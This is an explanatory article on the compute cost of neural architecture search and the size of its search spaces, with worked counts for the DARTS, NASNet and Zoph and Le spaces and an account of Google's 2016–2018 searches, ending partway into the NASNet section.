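# The cost of neural architecture search and the size of its search spaces

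## What architecture search is and how its cost is counted

Neural architecture search automates the design of a neural network's structure. A program proposes a candidate network, measures how well it performs, and uses the result to choose the next candidate. White, Safari and colleagues (2023), in *Neural Architecture Search*, date the first attempts to the late 1980s, though the idea drew little attention until Barret Zoph and Quoc Le of Google published a search that used 800 GPUs. The amount of computing a search needs depends on a few quantities, most of which are easy to count.

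### Networks, training and data

A neural network is a series of mathematical operations, arranged in layers, that turns an input such as the pixels of a photograph into an output such as a guess at what the photograph shows. Its architecture is the number of layers, what each one computes, how wide each one is, and which earlier layers feed into it. Most layers contain adjustable numbers called weights. The architecture determines how many weights there are and where they act, but not their values.

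Training finds the values of the weights, which start out random. The training program runs a small batch of examples with known answers through the network, computes the loss (a number that measures how wrong the outputs are), and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. Then it takes the next batch. One pass through all the training examples is an epoch, and a full training run often takes tens or hundreds of epochs. Since a network can memorise its training examples, experimenters hold back some of the data as a validation set and judge the network by its accuracy there. A search that compares thousands of networks on one validation set tends to pick one whose accuracy there is slightly inflated by luck, so careful experimenters keep a separate test set out of the search and use it for the final figure.

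Nearly all of this work is multiplying large tables of numbers, and accelerators are chips built to do that fast. *An Introduction to Neural Architecture Search for Convolutional Networks* (Kyriakides and Margaritis, 2020) notes that the usual ones are GPUs, which began as graphics chips, and TPUs, which Google designs for neural networks.

Papers in this literature often use three datasets. CIFAR-10 contains 60,000 colour images of 32 × 32 pixels in 10 classes. Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset* splits them into 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. ImageNet is a far larger collection of labelled photographs. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*, by Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014), describes the yearly competition based on it. The 2010 competition version has roughly 1.3 million training images in 1,000 classes, according to *Improving neural networks by preventing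 co-adaptation of feature detectors* (2012). Penn Treebank is a small body of English text for testing whether a network can predict the next word. The version used in *Pointer Sentinel Mixture Models* (2016) has 929,000 training words and a vocabulary of 10,000.

The choice of dataset strongly affects how much compute a search needs. An epoch on ImageNet covers 26 times as many images as one on CIFAR-10, and each image has 64 times as many pixels at a common working size of 256 × 256. Many searches therefore test candidates on CIFAR-10 and train only the best one on ImageNet.

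### The three parts of a search

The earlier survey *Neural Architecture Search* (Elsken, Metzen and Hutter, 2019) divides a search into three parts, which most later papers have kept. The search space is the set of all architectures that the program can propose. People define this space, and their assumptions shape it. A narrow space of sensible designs is easier to search but less likely to contain anything new. The search strategy is the rule for choosing the next candidate. Evaluation, which the survey calls performance estimation, is how the program estimates how good a candidate is, most simply by training it and testing it on the validation set.

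White and colleagues write the goal as one optimisation problem inside another. For a search space A, find the architecture a that solves

minimise L_val(w\*(a), a) over all a in A, where w\*(a) is the w that minimises L_train(w, a).

Here w stands for the weights, L_train for the loss on the training data and L_val for the loss on the validation data. Solving the inner problem, finding w\*(a), requires a full training run. The outer problem requires solving the inner one again for every architecture being compared, which is why architecture search takes so much computation.

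In an evolutionary search on CIFAR-10, for example, the program picks one of the better networks it has tried so far, changes one layer, and sends the new description to an idle GPU. Software there builds the network with fresh random weights, trains it for, say, 20 epochs, and returns the percentage of validation images it classifies correctly, such as 91.3%. The program stores the description with its score, discards an old entry, then repeats the loop with another network to modify. Random search runs the same loop but uses the scores only at the end. A reinforcement learning search uses them to adjust a second neural network, the controller, which generates the descriptions of candidates.

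When the search has used up its budget, the best candidates usually get a longer training run than was practical for every candidate. In *Agentic Neural Architecture Search*, for instance, Jeong, Kim and Kim (2026) train each candidate for 30% of its intended epochs, up to a limit of one GPU-hour, then train the eight best in full. White and colleagues point out that the three-part scheme is a poor fit for methods in which all candidates share one set of trained weights, because choosing and evaluating can then happen within a single training run.

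Hyperparameter tuning is the search for good values of any setting that training does not learn, such as the size of each weight adjustment. Architecture search is a special case of it. According to *Hyperparameter Optimization in Machine Learning* (2024), architecture search deals only with the settings that define the network's structure, which are usually more numerous, discrete, and dependent on one another. For example, the width of layer nine means nothing in a network with eight layers.

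### The cost formula

The compute that a search consumes is

total compute = number of candidates × compute per candidate + the strategy's own overhead.

The usual unit is the GPU-hour, one GPU working for one hour, or the GPU-day, which is 24 GPU-hours. The two are easy to confuse. *KNAS* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) reports that the 28-day search on 800 GPUs took 22,400 GPU-hours, but 800 × 28 gives the number of GPU-days, and the search took 537,600 GPU-hours.

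How long anybody has to wait is a separate matter:

wall-clock time = total compute ÷ number of accelerators kept busy.

Ignoring overhead, a hypothetical search that trains 10,000 candidates for 2 GPU-hours each uses 20,000 GPU-hours, or about 833 GPU-days. The search would take two years and three months on one GPU, or 40 hours on 500 GPUs that each train 20 candidates in turn. The compute is the same in both cases, and the chips use nearly the same amount of electricity. Only training fewer candidates or using less compute to evaluate each one reduces the total. If 6 minutes of training were enough to judge a candidate, the search would need 1,000 GPU-hours, which is about 42 days on one GPU or 2 hours on 500.

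A published total may cover only part of a search's cost. In *Large Language Model-Guided Evolutionary Discovery of Native Neural Architectures*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for networks that communicate in brief pulses, somewhat as nerve cells do. They estimated the cost of training their candidates at 132 GPU-days, or about 3,170 GPU-hours. The cost of running the language model that wrote the candidates would be additional.

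Some researchers first measure a search in training epochs. For an evolutionary search on MNIST, a dataset of small images of handwritten digits, *A Neural Architecture Search Method using Auxiliary Evaluation Metric* (2025) multiplies the number of generations, the networks in each generation, the values tried for one parameter and the epochs in each training run: 50 × 50 × 10 × 4 = 100,000 epochs. The search took 6 to 7 GPU-days, or between 5 and 6 seconds an epoch. On CIFAR-100, a dataset similar to CIFAR-10 but with 100 classes, the same method needed roughly twice as many epochs (220,500) and about six times the compute (37 to 39 GPU-days), or about 15 seconds an epoch.

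A GPU-hour is also a loose unit, because GPUs and the programs that feed them data differ in speed. Xu and colleagues allow 2,160 seconds to train and test one network from a standard benchmark space on CIFAR-10. *OptiProxy-NAS* (Lyu, Cui and colleagues, 2025) gives a little over 15 GPU-hours for 100 networks from the same space on the same dataset, or about 540 seconds each. This fourfold gap does not reflect a difference between the networks. Xu and colleagues declined to use the benchmark's published timings because its makers had used several workers per training run, while Xu and colleagues used one. A single cost figure is therefore rarely enough, and *Structured Progressive Knowledge Activation for LLM-Driven Neural Architecture Search* (2026) reports five: candidates proposed, GPU-hours, wall-clock hours, average training time per candidate, and calls to a language model.

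### Where the compute goes

In most searches the overhead term is small enough to drop. Xu and colleagues timed several strategies on a single V100, a data-centre GPU from 2017, and found that evaluation took almost all of the search time, while the remaining steps took a few seconds. They allowed each candidate 2,160 seconds for CIFAR-10, 4,600 for CIFAR-100 and 10,000 for a shrunken version of ImageNet. Their totals of 216,000, 460,000 and 1 million seconds (2.5, 5.3 and 11.6 GPU-days) each correspond to 100 candidates. They report the same totals for random search, reinforcement learning and evolution because they left out the few seconds by which the strategies differed.

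Newer measurements also show that the search strategy itself adds little to the running time, at least when it is an ordinary program. Lyu and colleagues use a more elaborate strategy than most, which trains a small network to predict the accuracy of architectures and then follows that network's gradients towards promising ones. These steps added 20 seconds to the 15 GPU-hours of training, or 0.037% of the running time. *NepScript Genesis* (2026), a search for networks that generate images of handwritten Devanagari digits, compared random sampling with two strategies that learn from earlier results. All three finished in 56 to 58 minutes.

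One might expect large language models to change this, since they are themselves expensive to run, and the accounts of Jeong and colleagues show that they can. They had a language model plan the candidates and write the code for them, and ran the search on 17 tasks for a total of $988, of which $220 went on the language model. The proportion varied widely from task to task. On a medical task, the reading of electrocardiograms, the language model came to $9 out of $102. On NinaPro, where the network has to recognise hand gestures from muscle signals and candidates train quickly, it cost $9.69 and the GPUs $1.95. So the rule that evaluation dominates is really a statement about how long candidates take to train. It holds with room to spare when a training run lasts an hour, and it can fail when training is very cheap and an expensive model does the proposing. (These are rental prices for old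 GPUs, which flatter the hardware side of the bill.)

### Why more machines shorten the wait

Architecture search is unusually easy to spread over many machines because each candidate has its own weights and trains independently. The machine that runs the strategy sends out a description of a candidate, perhaps a few lines long, and later receives a score. The search can therefore use slow links, or machines in different buildings, provided that each candidate fits on one accelerator. By contrast, when one very large network is trained across many accelerators, they typically have to exchange weight adjustments at every step, thousands of times an hour, over a fast and expensive connection.

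Some search strategies are easier to run in parallel than others. Kyriakides and Margaritis call evolution almost "embarrassingly parallel" because each generation supplies a pool of networks to train at once. The term describes work that splits easily into independent pieces. They find reinforcement learning less straightforward to parallelize.

The search loop still limits how much training candidates in parallel can help. With 10,000 GPUs, the invented search above could train all its candidates at once and finish in 2 hours, but the strategy would have to choose every candidate before seeing any scores, which amounts to random sampling. A strategy that learns from results loses part of its advantage as batches grow, because it chooses more candidates without seeing the others' scores. If it waits for the whole batch to finish before choosing again, the GPUs that trained the faster candidates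 sit idle until the slowest one is done.

The formula for wall-clock time therefore uses the number of accelerators kept busy, not the number available. Jeong and colleagues trained one candidate per GPU on a machine with eight. Their CIFAR-100 search used 285 GPU-hours in 43 hours, an average of between six and seven busy GPUs. Their search on AddNIST, another classification task, used 170 GPU-hours in 78 hours, an average of just over two. Most of the idle time fell in the opening phase, when the language model proposed up to eight networks per round and processed their scores before the next round. That phase took 67 hours but used only 103 GPU-hours of training. The evolutionary phase that followed kept about six GPUs busy. *A Neural Architecture Search Method using Auxiliary Evaluation Metric* counts GPU time as the number of cards multiplied by the running time, which would give 624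 GPU-hours for the AddNIST search instead of 170.

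## How large the search spaces are and why they cannot be searched exhaustively

The cost formula counts the candidates that a search trains, usually hundreds or thousands, but the search space they come from is far larger. When the decisions that define an architecture are independent, the size of the space is the product of the number of options for each decision. *Debiased One-shot NAS via Density-aware Sampling* (2026) uses a small example, NAS-Bench-Macro, which offers 3 options in each of 8 layers and so contains 3^8 = 6,561 networks. With 40 layers, the same 3 options would give about 10^19 networks.

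Researchers have trained every network in a few fairly small search spaces, such as NAS-Bench-101 and NAS-Bench-201, but the best-known searches used much larger ones.

### Choosing each layer separately

Zoph and Le (2016), in *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning*, used a controller to design convolutional networks for CIFAR-10 one layer at a time. Each convolutional layer slides a set of small filters over the image and records how strongly each filter responds at every position. For each layer, the controller picks a filter height of 1, 3, 5 or 7 pixels, a width from the same list, and 24, 36, 48 or 64 filters, which gives 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 options. The best network from the first version of the search had 15 layers, and at that depth there are 64^15 = 2^90, or about 1.2 × 10^27, combinations of these options.

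The controller also decides which earlier layers feed into each layer. The second layer has one earlier layer to choose from, the third has two, and the fifteenth has fourteen, so there are 1 + 2 + ... + 14 = 105 yes-or-no decisions. These allow 2^105 wiring patterns, about 4.1 × 10^31. The whole space therefore has

64^15 × 2^105 = 2^195 ≈ 5.0 × 10^58

descriptions. The wiring contributes more than the layers do, and its share grows with depth, because the number of possible links rises roughly with the square of the number of layers. At 6 layers, where the search began, the count is only 2^51, or 2.3 × 10^15.

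In a second version, the controller also chose each layer's stride, the number of pixels the filter moves at each step, from 1 to 3 in each direction. This raises the options per layer from 64 to 576. The best network in that version had 20 layers, and at that depth the count is about 2.5 × 10^112.

For the text of Penn Treebank, Zoph and Le searched for a recurrent cell, a small module that a network applies once per word while carrying a memory forward. The cell is a tree of 15 nodes, 8 of them leaves. At each node the controller chooses one of 2 ways to combine two inputs (addition or multiplication) and one of 4 functions to apply to the result, which gives 8 options. Zoph and Le give the size of this space as about 6 × 10^16 without showing how they calculated it, but the following count matches their figure. The 15 nodes and one more step that brings the memory into the cell, also with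 8 options, give 8^16 ≈ 2.8 × 10^14 combinations. Two more decisions, with 15 options each, determine which nodes connect to the memory, and multiplying by 15² = 225 gives 6.3 × 10^16. The controller could evaluate up to 15,000 designs, or about one in every 4 trillion.

### Designing one cell and repeating it

In *Learning Transferable Architectures for Scalable Image Recognition* (2017), Zoph, Vasudevan and colleagues searched for a cell instead of a whole network, and built the network (NASNet) by stacking copies of the cell. A cell contains five blocks. Each block takes two inputs, applies one operation to each, and combines the results.

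The first block chooses each input from 2 possibilities, the outputs of the two preceding cells. Its own output then becomes available to the second block, which has 3 possibilities, and so on up to 6 for the fifth. Since every block makes this choice twice, the inputs contribute (2·3·4·5·6)² = 720² = 518,400 combinations. Each block also picks two operations from a list of 13 and one of 2 ways to combine the results, or 13² × 2 = 338 options. One cell therefore has

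(2·3·4·5·6)² × (13² × 2)^5 ≈ 2.3 × 10^18

descriptions. The search designs two cells, a normal one that preserves the height and width of the data and a reduction cell that halves them. The total is the square of the figure for one cell, about 5.2 × 10^36.

Small changes to the available choices change this number greatly. With 8 operations instead of 13, and no choice of how to combine results, one cell would have 720² × 8^10 ≈ 5.6 × 10^14 descriptions. *DARTS* (Liu, Simonyan and Yang, 2018) quotes this figure for PNAS, an earlier search that designed only one type of cell.

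The DARTS space is similar but somewhat smaller. Each cell has four intermediate nodes, and each node takes its inputs from two different earlier nodes. The first node has only one possible pair, and the later ones have 3, 6 and 10, so there are 1·3·6·10 = 180 ways to wire a cell. Each of the eight resulting connections carries one of 7 operations. For two cells the count is

(180 × 7^8)² ≈ (1.04 × 10^9)² ≈ 1.1 × 10^18,

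which Liu and colleagues round to 10^18. Repetition keeps the number this low. Their final CIFAR-10 network stacks 20 cells, and if each of the 20 had its own design, the space would contain about 10^180 networks.

Some papers give the size of the DARTS space as 10^25. *Neural Ensemble Search via Bayesian Sampling* (Shu, Chen and colleagues, 2021) uses that figure to explain why training every candidate separately is infeasible. The figure also comes from Liu and colleagues, who calculated it for an earlier stage of the method. During the search, all 14 possible connections in a cell remain open, and each can carry one of the 7 operations or nothing. This gives 8^14 ≈ 4.4 × 10^12 configurations per cell and roughly 10^25 for two cells. At the end, the method cuts each node down to two inputs, which reduces the number of networks it can return to 10^18.

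### Repeating a cell when the copies may differ

Repeating part of a network enlarges the search space when each copy gets its own design. *Scalable Reinforcement-Learning-Based Neural Architecture Search for Cancer Deep Learning Research* (Balaprakash, Wild and colleagues, 2019) describes a search at Argonne National Laboratory for networks that predict how tumour cells respond to pairs of drugs. A typical node in its search space has 13 options: do nothing, use one of nine dense layers (three widths, each with three possible activation functions), or use one of three dropout layers. In a dense layer every output depends on every input, while a dropout layer switches off a random share of its inputs during training.

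The smaller version of the space has 12 such nodes, each with 13 options, plus one decision with 9 options about extra connections. This gives 13^12 × 9 ≈ 2.1 × 10^14 combinations, which matches the published figure of 2.0968 × 10^14. The part of the network that reads the second drug reuses the layers for the first, so it adds no decisions.

In the larger version, the middle cell appears eight times instead of once. Each copy has three nodes and its own decision about connections, which brings the number of nodes to 33: six before the repeated cells, 24 inside them and three after. The connection decision has 9 options in the first copy and gains one in every later copy, because there is one more earlier cell to connect to. The direct count is therefore

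13^33 × (9·10·11·12·13·14·15·16) ≈ 5.8 × 10^36 × 5.2 × 10^8 ≈ 2.987 × 10^45.

Balaprakash and colleagues report a size of 2.987 × 10^44. The leading digits match those of the direct count, so the printed exponent is probably one too low. By the direct count, adding seven cells makes the space 1.4 × 10^31 times as large.

The published size of another of their spaces, for a task called Uno, fits its description less well. The description lists 15 nodes with 13 options each, which would make 5.1 × 10^16 networks, but the printed total is 2.3298 × 10^13, which is what 12 nodes would give. Published sizes can evidently be wrong by a few powers of ten, though such an error makes little difference to whether anyone could search the larger spaces exhaustively.

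### The time an exhaustive search would take

Suppose a machine could evaluate one candidate every second. A year has about 3.2 × 10^7 seconds, so the 10^18 candidates of the DARTS space would take one machine 3.2 × 10^10 years, more than twice the age of the universe. A million machines would need about 32,000 years. The table gives the corresponding times for the other spaces.

| Search space | Descriptions | Years on a million machines at one candidate per second |
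|---|---|---|
| Argonne drug response, small | 2.1 × 10^14 | 6.6 |
| Zoph and Le, recurrent cell | 6 × 10^16 | 1,900 |
| DARTS, two cells | 10^18 | 32,000 |
| NASNet, two cells | 5.2 × 10^36 | 1.7 × 10^23 |
| Argonne drug response, large (direct count) | 3.0 × 10^45 | 9.5 × 10^31 |
| Zoph and Le, 15 convolutional layers | 5.0 × 10^58 | 1.6 × 10^45 |

Assuming one second per network is very optimistic. For a comparison with random search, Liu and colleagues trained 24 random DARTS networks for 100 epochs, which took 4 GPU-days in total, or 4 hours per network. At that speed, a million GPUs would need about 460 million years to cover the whole space.

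Faster hardware does not help much, because adding ten yes-or-no decisions to a search space multiplies the number of candidates by about 1,000, which cancels a thousandfold gain in speed. A laboratory with 1,000 GPUs that spends one GPU-hour on each candidate can train 8.8 million networks in a year. Twenty-three yes-or-no decisions produce nearly that many candidates.

### Duplicates and invalid designs

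These products count descriptions, and many descriptions can stand for the same network. When a NASNet block adds a filtered copy of input A to a pooled copy of input B, the order of the two doesn't affect the result. If the block instead joins them end to end, swapping them only changes the order of the data, and the next layer can learn either order equally well. Counting each such pair once reduces the number of descriptions of a NASNet cell from 2.3 × 10^18 to 8.0 × 10^16.

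The order of the blocks creates more duplicates, because swapping two blocks that do not feed each other leaves the cell unchanged. Five blocks have at most 5·4·3·2·1 = 120 orders, so at least 6.6 × 10^14 designs per cell remain after removing both kinds of duplicate. Two cells together still have more than 4 × 10^29 possible designs.

Liu and colleagues point out that their count ignores graph isomorphism, so it treats two graphs as different even if they differ only in how their nodes are numbered. Each cell's four nodes have at most 24 orders, so removing duplicates would shrink the two-cell space by a factor of at most 576, to 1.9 × 10^15. At 4 hours per candidate, a million GPUs would still need about 850,000 years.

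The Argonne space contains duplicate networks because a node can be set to do nothing. A chain of three nodes with two dense layers and one idle node computes the same function wherever the idle node is placed. Of the 13³ = 2,197 possible chains, 12³ + 12² + 12 + 1 = 1,885 are distinct. The smaller version of the space contains four of these three-node chains, and removing the duplicates reduces that version from 2.1 × 10^14 networks to 1.1 × 10^14.

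Counting the same network under several layer orders has a limited effect on the size of a large space, because the number of orders grows more slowly than the number of wiring patterns. Fifteen layers can be ordered in about 1.3 × 10^12 ways. Even if each network in the 2016 convolutional space appeared that many times, there would still be 4 × 10^46 different networks.

Other descriptions do not produce a usable network. In the space of Zoph and Le, a random set of links can leave a layer without an input or output, or join layers whose outputs differ in size. Their program repairs these networks by giving the original image to any layer without an input, collecting unused outputs at the end, and padding smaller outputs with zeros.

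Some designs are valid but need more resources than the target hardware has. According to Heidorn, Hannig and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Sampling-Based Neural Architecture Search for Resource-Constrained Microcontroller Targets*, this may be true of a significant portion of the candidates in typical search spaces when the target is a microcontroller, a small chip for embedded devices.

*Searching for Autoregressive Neural Architectures from Fundamental Operations* (Woehrle, Ericsson and colleagues, 2026) had to exclude a subtler kind of invalid design in its search for networks that predict the next item in a sequence. Such a network receives the whole sequence at once during training, so a badly wired one can copy the next item from its input instead of predicting it. It runs without errors and gets excellent scores, but is useless after training. The search program therefore tracks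 which values contain information about future items, and either hides those values or rules out operations that would leak the information.

Filtering out invalid designs avoids wasted evaluations, but the larger spaces are still too big to search exhaustively. If 99.9% of the DARTS space were invalid, 10^15 candidates would remain.

### Spaces without an upper limit

All the spaces so far have a fixed number of decisions, a limit that a grammar removes. A grammar is a set of rules that replace placeholders with operations, further placeholders, or both, until only operations remain. *Construction of Hierarchical Neural Architecture Search Spaces based on Context-free Grammars* (Schrodi, Stoll and colleagues, 2022) gives a small example. One rule turns the placeholder A into a residual block, in which data can bypass part of the computation. The block has three slots, each labelled B, and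 each B becomes either a convolution or an identity operation, which passes its input on unchanged. This makes 2³ = 8 versions of A. A second rule, which turns A into a plain sequence of three Bs, brings the total to 16. A rule that puts three As in a row then gives 16³ = 4,096 networks.

In general, the number of networks that a placeholder A can produce is

f(A) = the sum, over all rules for A, of the product of f(B) over all placeholders B in the rule,

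where a rule without placeholders counts as 1. Schrodi and colleagues use this formula to measure an extended version of NAS-Bench-201, in which the search also designs the overall layout of the network. The original has about 15,000 architectures, and the extended version has about 10^446.

The formula works only if no placeholder can lead back to itself. In another of their examples, S can be replaced by a sequence of three Ss, a residual block of three Ss, or one of three basic operations. Allowing one level of replacement gives 3 networks, allowing up to two gives 3 + 2 × 3³ = 57, up to three gives 370,389, up to four about 10^17, and up to five about 2 × 10^51. The rules don't limit the number of levels, so the space is infinite.

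The DARTS space contains only stacks of convolutional cells, and Woehrle and colleagues note that no search inside it could have found the transformer, the design behind today's language models. *einspace* (Ericsson, Espinosa and colleagues, 2024) therefore uses a grammar built from more basic operations, such as copying data, adding, multiplying matrices and reordering. Its space includes convolutional networks, transformers and mixtures of the two. The grammar's rules can be applied any number of times, and each has a probability that helps control the complexity of randomly generated networks.

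Search spaces made of program code are just as open-ended. In the agentic search of Jeong and colleagues, a language model starts from an existing network and writes a program with 10 to 20 slots for interchangeable parts. If each slot had four alternatives, 10 slots would allow about a million combinations and 20 slots about 10^12. Those numbers cover only one program, and there is no limit to how many the model could write.

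In an infinite space, a search depends heavily on how it generates candidates, because a network in the space may have almost no chance of being generated. A standard convolutional block in einspace consists of a convolution, a normalisation step and an activation function, with a skip connection that carries the input around all three. Ericsson and colleagues show how the grammar produces this block through a series of 16 choices. If every alternative at each step were equally likely, and ignoring the checks on data shapes, this exact series would come up once in about 3.4 billion attempts. A few other series build the same block, but they improve the odds only slightly. The real probabilities in einspace are different, so the figure is only an illustration.

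In *IBUS*, Artykbayev, Rapp and colleagues (2026) generated 2,000 random architectures with einspace and 2,000 with their own method, and counted the convolutions and skip connections in each set. The einspace samples rarely contained either, although both are central to modern image networks. This is because einspace generates networks from the top down, so a useful pattern appears only if a long series of choices happens to produce it.

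IBUS builds networks from the bottom up, starting with a pool of basic operations. It joins some of them into a larger block, checks that the parts fit together, and adds the block to the pool. Later steps can use that block as a single part, so a skip connection needs to arise only once before it can appear in many networks. The pool can also start with pieces of existing designs. With the same evolutionary search settings, IBUS had a higher mean accuracy than einspace on all seven tasks tested, by up to 13.7 percentage points. IBUS is both a new search space and a new sampling method, so the gain may not come entirely from the sampling.

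Finite spaces have a milder version of this problem. In the 15-layer space of Zoph and Le, a randomly drawn description averages about 52 of the 105 possible links, and 99.7% of such descriptions have between 37 and 68. The space includes a simple chain of layers, with 14 links, but random sampling would almost never produce it. *A Multi-objective Evolutionary Algorithm Based on Bi-population with Uniform Sampling* (2026) similarly finds that existing searches explore very simple and very complex networks inadequately, and proposes sampling more evenly across levels of complexity.

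### Size and difficulty

Most searches need only a good network, and the size of the space does not determine how hard one is to find. A space of 10^36 networks is therefore not necessarily harder to search than one of 10^18. The larger space would be harder if the aim were to find the single best network. For example, 15,000 random draws from a space of 6 × 10^16 recurrent cells have about a 1 in 4 trillion chance of including the best one.

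Suppose that a fraction p of all candidates is good enough. The chance that n random draws all miss is (1 − p)^n. If one candidate in a thousand is good enough, about 3,000 draws will find one with 95% probability, whether the space contains a billion networks or 10^58. In general, reaching 95% takes about 3/p draws for a space of any size. In an infinite space, p is the probability that the sampling method produces a good network, so changing the method can make the same space easier or harder to search.

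Published comparisons with random search fit this account. In the DARTS space, Liu and colleagues drew 24 random networks and kept the best, which had a test error of 3.29% on CIFAR-10. Their own method reached 2.76% with similar compute. The best of 24 draws has a 95% chance of being in the top 12% of the space, so much of the space evidently consists of respectable networks. Zoph and colleagues also describe random search as slightly worse than reinforcement learning in the NASNet space, which is about 5 × 10^18 times as large, although the best network from reinforcement learning was more than one percentage point more accurate. They took the small gap as a sign that the space was well constructed.

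This is partly because people had already made many of the important design decisions. Schrodi and colleagues cite research on the DARTS space which found that the hand-designed layout around the cells mattered more than the cells themselves.

Zoph and Le enlarged their search spaces in two experiments, with different results. In the first, they repeated the search for a recurrent cell with one more way of combining inputs and one more activation function. By the count above, this made the space about 23,000 times as large, yet the same method found cells of roughly comparable quality. In the second, they added strides to the convolutional space, and the error of the best network rose from 5.50% to 6.01%. Adding strides may have lowered the share of good candidates, because one badly placed stride can discard most of the image and ruin an otherwise good network. Each experiment is a single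 comparison, and the two convolutional networks also differed in depth.

Good candidates appear to be much rarer in spaces with few built-in assumptions. Ericsson and colleagues found that random search did poorly on many tasks in einspace, and they contrast einspace with highly engineered spaces, where a large proportion of networks are strong. They also describe AutoML-Zero, which starts from elementary mathematical operations and needed several thousand processors for several days to rediscover components as basic as a linear layer. Larger spaces are therefore often harder to search, because relaxing the assumptions usually adds many more bad designs than good ones.

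A search that learns from its results can do better than 3/p draws if good networks resemble one another. Schrodi and colleagues searched their space of 10^446 architectures with Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to the scores so far and uses it to choose the next candidate. The networks they found beat the best earlier results on six of eight datasets and matched them on the other two. Evolutionary search did not do particularly well in the same space, so the result depended on the strategy. But Woehrle and colleagues used evolutionary search in an extension of einspace for sequences and found capable small models without starting from any existing design.

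Nobody knows p, the fraction of candidates that are good enough, before a search begins, and measuring it takes a lot of computation. If 3,000 random draws contain no good network, the searcher can be 95% confident that fewer than about one candidate in a thousand is good enough. Evaluating those 3,000 networks would take 500 GPU-days at the 4 GPU-hours per network that Liu and colleagues used.

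## Google's searches for image networks, 2016 to 2018

Between 2016 and 2018, Google researchers published three searches for image networks, each of which used hundreds of GPUs for days or weeks. The first, by Zoph and Le, used reinforcement learning to design whole networks. The second also used reinforcement learning but searched for a cell, and produced NASNet (2017). The third used evolution to search for cells and produced AmoebaNet (2018). All three trained every candidate from scratch, but for fewer epochs than the final network.

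### Zoph and Le's controller

A list of choices can describe a convolutional network, and Zoph and Le had a second neural network write the list. This controller was a small LSTM (long short-term memory), a type of recurrent network then common in language processing. It makes one choice at a time. For the first layer, it assigns a probability to each possible filter height, the program draws a height according to those probabilities, and the result goes back into the controller as its next input. The filter width comes next, then the number of filters, then the second layer, so every choice can depend on the ones before it. For links between layers, the controller gives each earlier layer its own probability of feeding into the current one, and the program draws a yes or no for each.

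Software then builds the network and trains it for 50 epochs on 45,000 CIFAR-10 images, with another 5,000 used for validation. The reward is the cube of the highest validation accuracy in the last five epochs. Cubing gives more weight to differences among good networks. An extra percentage point of accuracy raises the reward by about 0.025 near 90%, but by less than 0.008 near 50%.

The controller cannot learn from this reward in the way that an ordinary network learns from its loss. Ordinary training needs to know how the loss changes when a weight shifts slightly, and there is no such slope between a filter height of 3 and one of 5. Zoph and Le therefore used REINFORCE, a rule from 1992 that needs only the scores. The goal is to maximise J(θ), the average reward of the networks that the controller produces when its weights are θ. The rule estimates the direction of improvement as

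∇J(θ) ≈ (1/m) Σₖ Σₜ ∇ log P(aₜ | a₁, …, aₜ₋₁; θ) × (Rₖ − b).

The sums run over the m networks in a batch and over the choices a₁, a₂, … that describe each network k. P is the probability the controller gave to a choice, Rₖ is the network's reward, and b is a baseline, a running average of earlier results. The term ∇ log P is the direction of change in the controller's weights that makes a choice more likely. The update multiplies this term by the reward minus the baseline. With a baseline of 0.729, for example, the update makes all the choices in a network with 92% accuracy (a reward of 0.779) a little more likely and those in a network with 88% accuracy (a reward of 0.681) less likely.

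Without the baseline, the rule would still be right on average. But because the rewards are all positive, every sampled choice would become more likely, and the good ones would become more likely than the others only over many samples.

Even with the baseline, each score carries little information. A 15-layer network requires 45 choices about filters and 105 about links, and all 150 get the same credit, including any bad choices in a good network. Only results from many networks can separate good choices from bad ones, which helps explain why the method needs thousands of candidates.

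### 800 networks at a time

Since one candidate could take hours to train, Zoph and Le ran 100 copies of the controller in parallel. Each copy proposed 8 networks, waited for all 8 to finish training, computed one update, and sent it to servers that stored the shared controller weights. This kept 800 networks training at once, each on its own GPU. The search covered 12,800 networks, so each GPU trained 16 in turn, and the controller received 1,600 updates.

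The copies did not wait for one another. While one copy's 8 networks were training, the other 99 copies would send in roughly one update each, so a typical update came from controller weights about a hundred steps old. This lag, which comes from running so many candidates at once, is noticeable in a search of only 1,600 steps.

The search started with 6-layer networks and added two layers after every 1,600 candidates. Zoph and Le then took the network with the best validation accuracy, tried a few settings for its final training, such as the learning rate (the size of the weight adjustments), and trained it until it converged. The table compares the results with DenseNet, a family of hand-designed networks in which each layer receives the outputs of all earlier layers in its block.

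| Network | Weights (millions) | CIFAR-10 test error |
|---|---|---|
| Search, 15 layers, no strides or pooling | 4.2 | 5.50% |
| Search, 39 layers, with pooling | 7.1 | 4.47% |
| The same network with 40 more filters per layer | 37.4 | 3.65% |
| DenseNet, 100 layers | 7.0 | 4.10% |
| DenseNet, 100 layers, wider | 27.2 | 3.74% |
| DenseNet-BC, 190 layers | 25.6 | 3.46% |

The 15-layer network had many rectangular filters and many links that skip a layer. When Zoph and Le removed all the skipping links, the error rose to 7.97%, so the controller had evidently found useful links. But the simple rule of linking every layer to every later one did almost as well, raising the error only slightly, to 5.56%.

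People contributed a good deal to the other two results. For the 39-layer network, the controller designed only 13 layers, each standing for a block of three, and the two pooling layers (which shrink the data) were placed at fixed positions. The 3.65% came from adding 40 filters to every layer after the search.

The comparison with DenseNet is also closer than the paper's abstract suggests. The search's best network had an error rate of 3.65% against DenseNet's 3.74%, a difference of 9 images out of 10,000, and each figure has a sampling error of about 0.19 percentage points. At 7 million weights DenseNet was better, with 4.10% against 4.47%, and the newest DenseNet beat every network the search had found. Zoph and Le replied to the last point that the newest DenseNet uses 1 × 1 convolutions to save weights and their networks did not, so the two are not exactly comparable. The search appears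 to have roughly matched the best human designs of 2016.

The search for a recurrent cell on Penn Treebank had a clearer result. It used a nearly identical controller and trained each candidate for 35 epochs. According to *Neural architecture search with reinforcement learning Zoph & Le, ICLR'17* (2017), a blog summary of the paper, 400 networks trained at a time on 400 CPUs. The best network with the new cell reached a perplexity of 62.4, compared with 66.0 for the best earlier network. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely words that would leave the same uncertainty about the next word, so lower is better. The cell also beat the standard LSTM cell at predicting text one character at a time, a task the search had not used.

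### NASNet: searching on small images for a cell to use on large ones

Running the same search directly on ImageNet would have taken far more computation, so Zoph and colleagues searched on CIFAR-10 for a normal cell and a reduction cell, and built the ImageNet networks from copies of them. People can choose the number of copies and the number of filters to suit the dataset, because neither is part of the search. ImageNet networks, for instance, have more reduction cells because the input images are larger. Only the design of the cells carries over, so Zoph and colleagues trained the weights of every ImageNet network from scratch.

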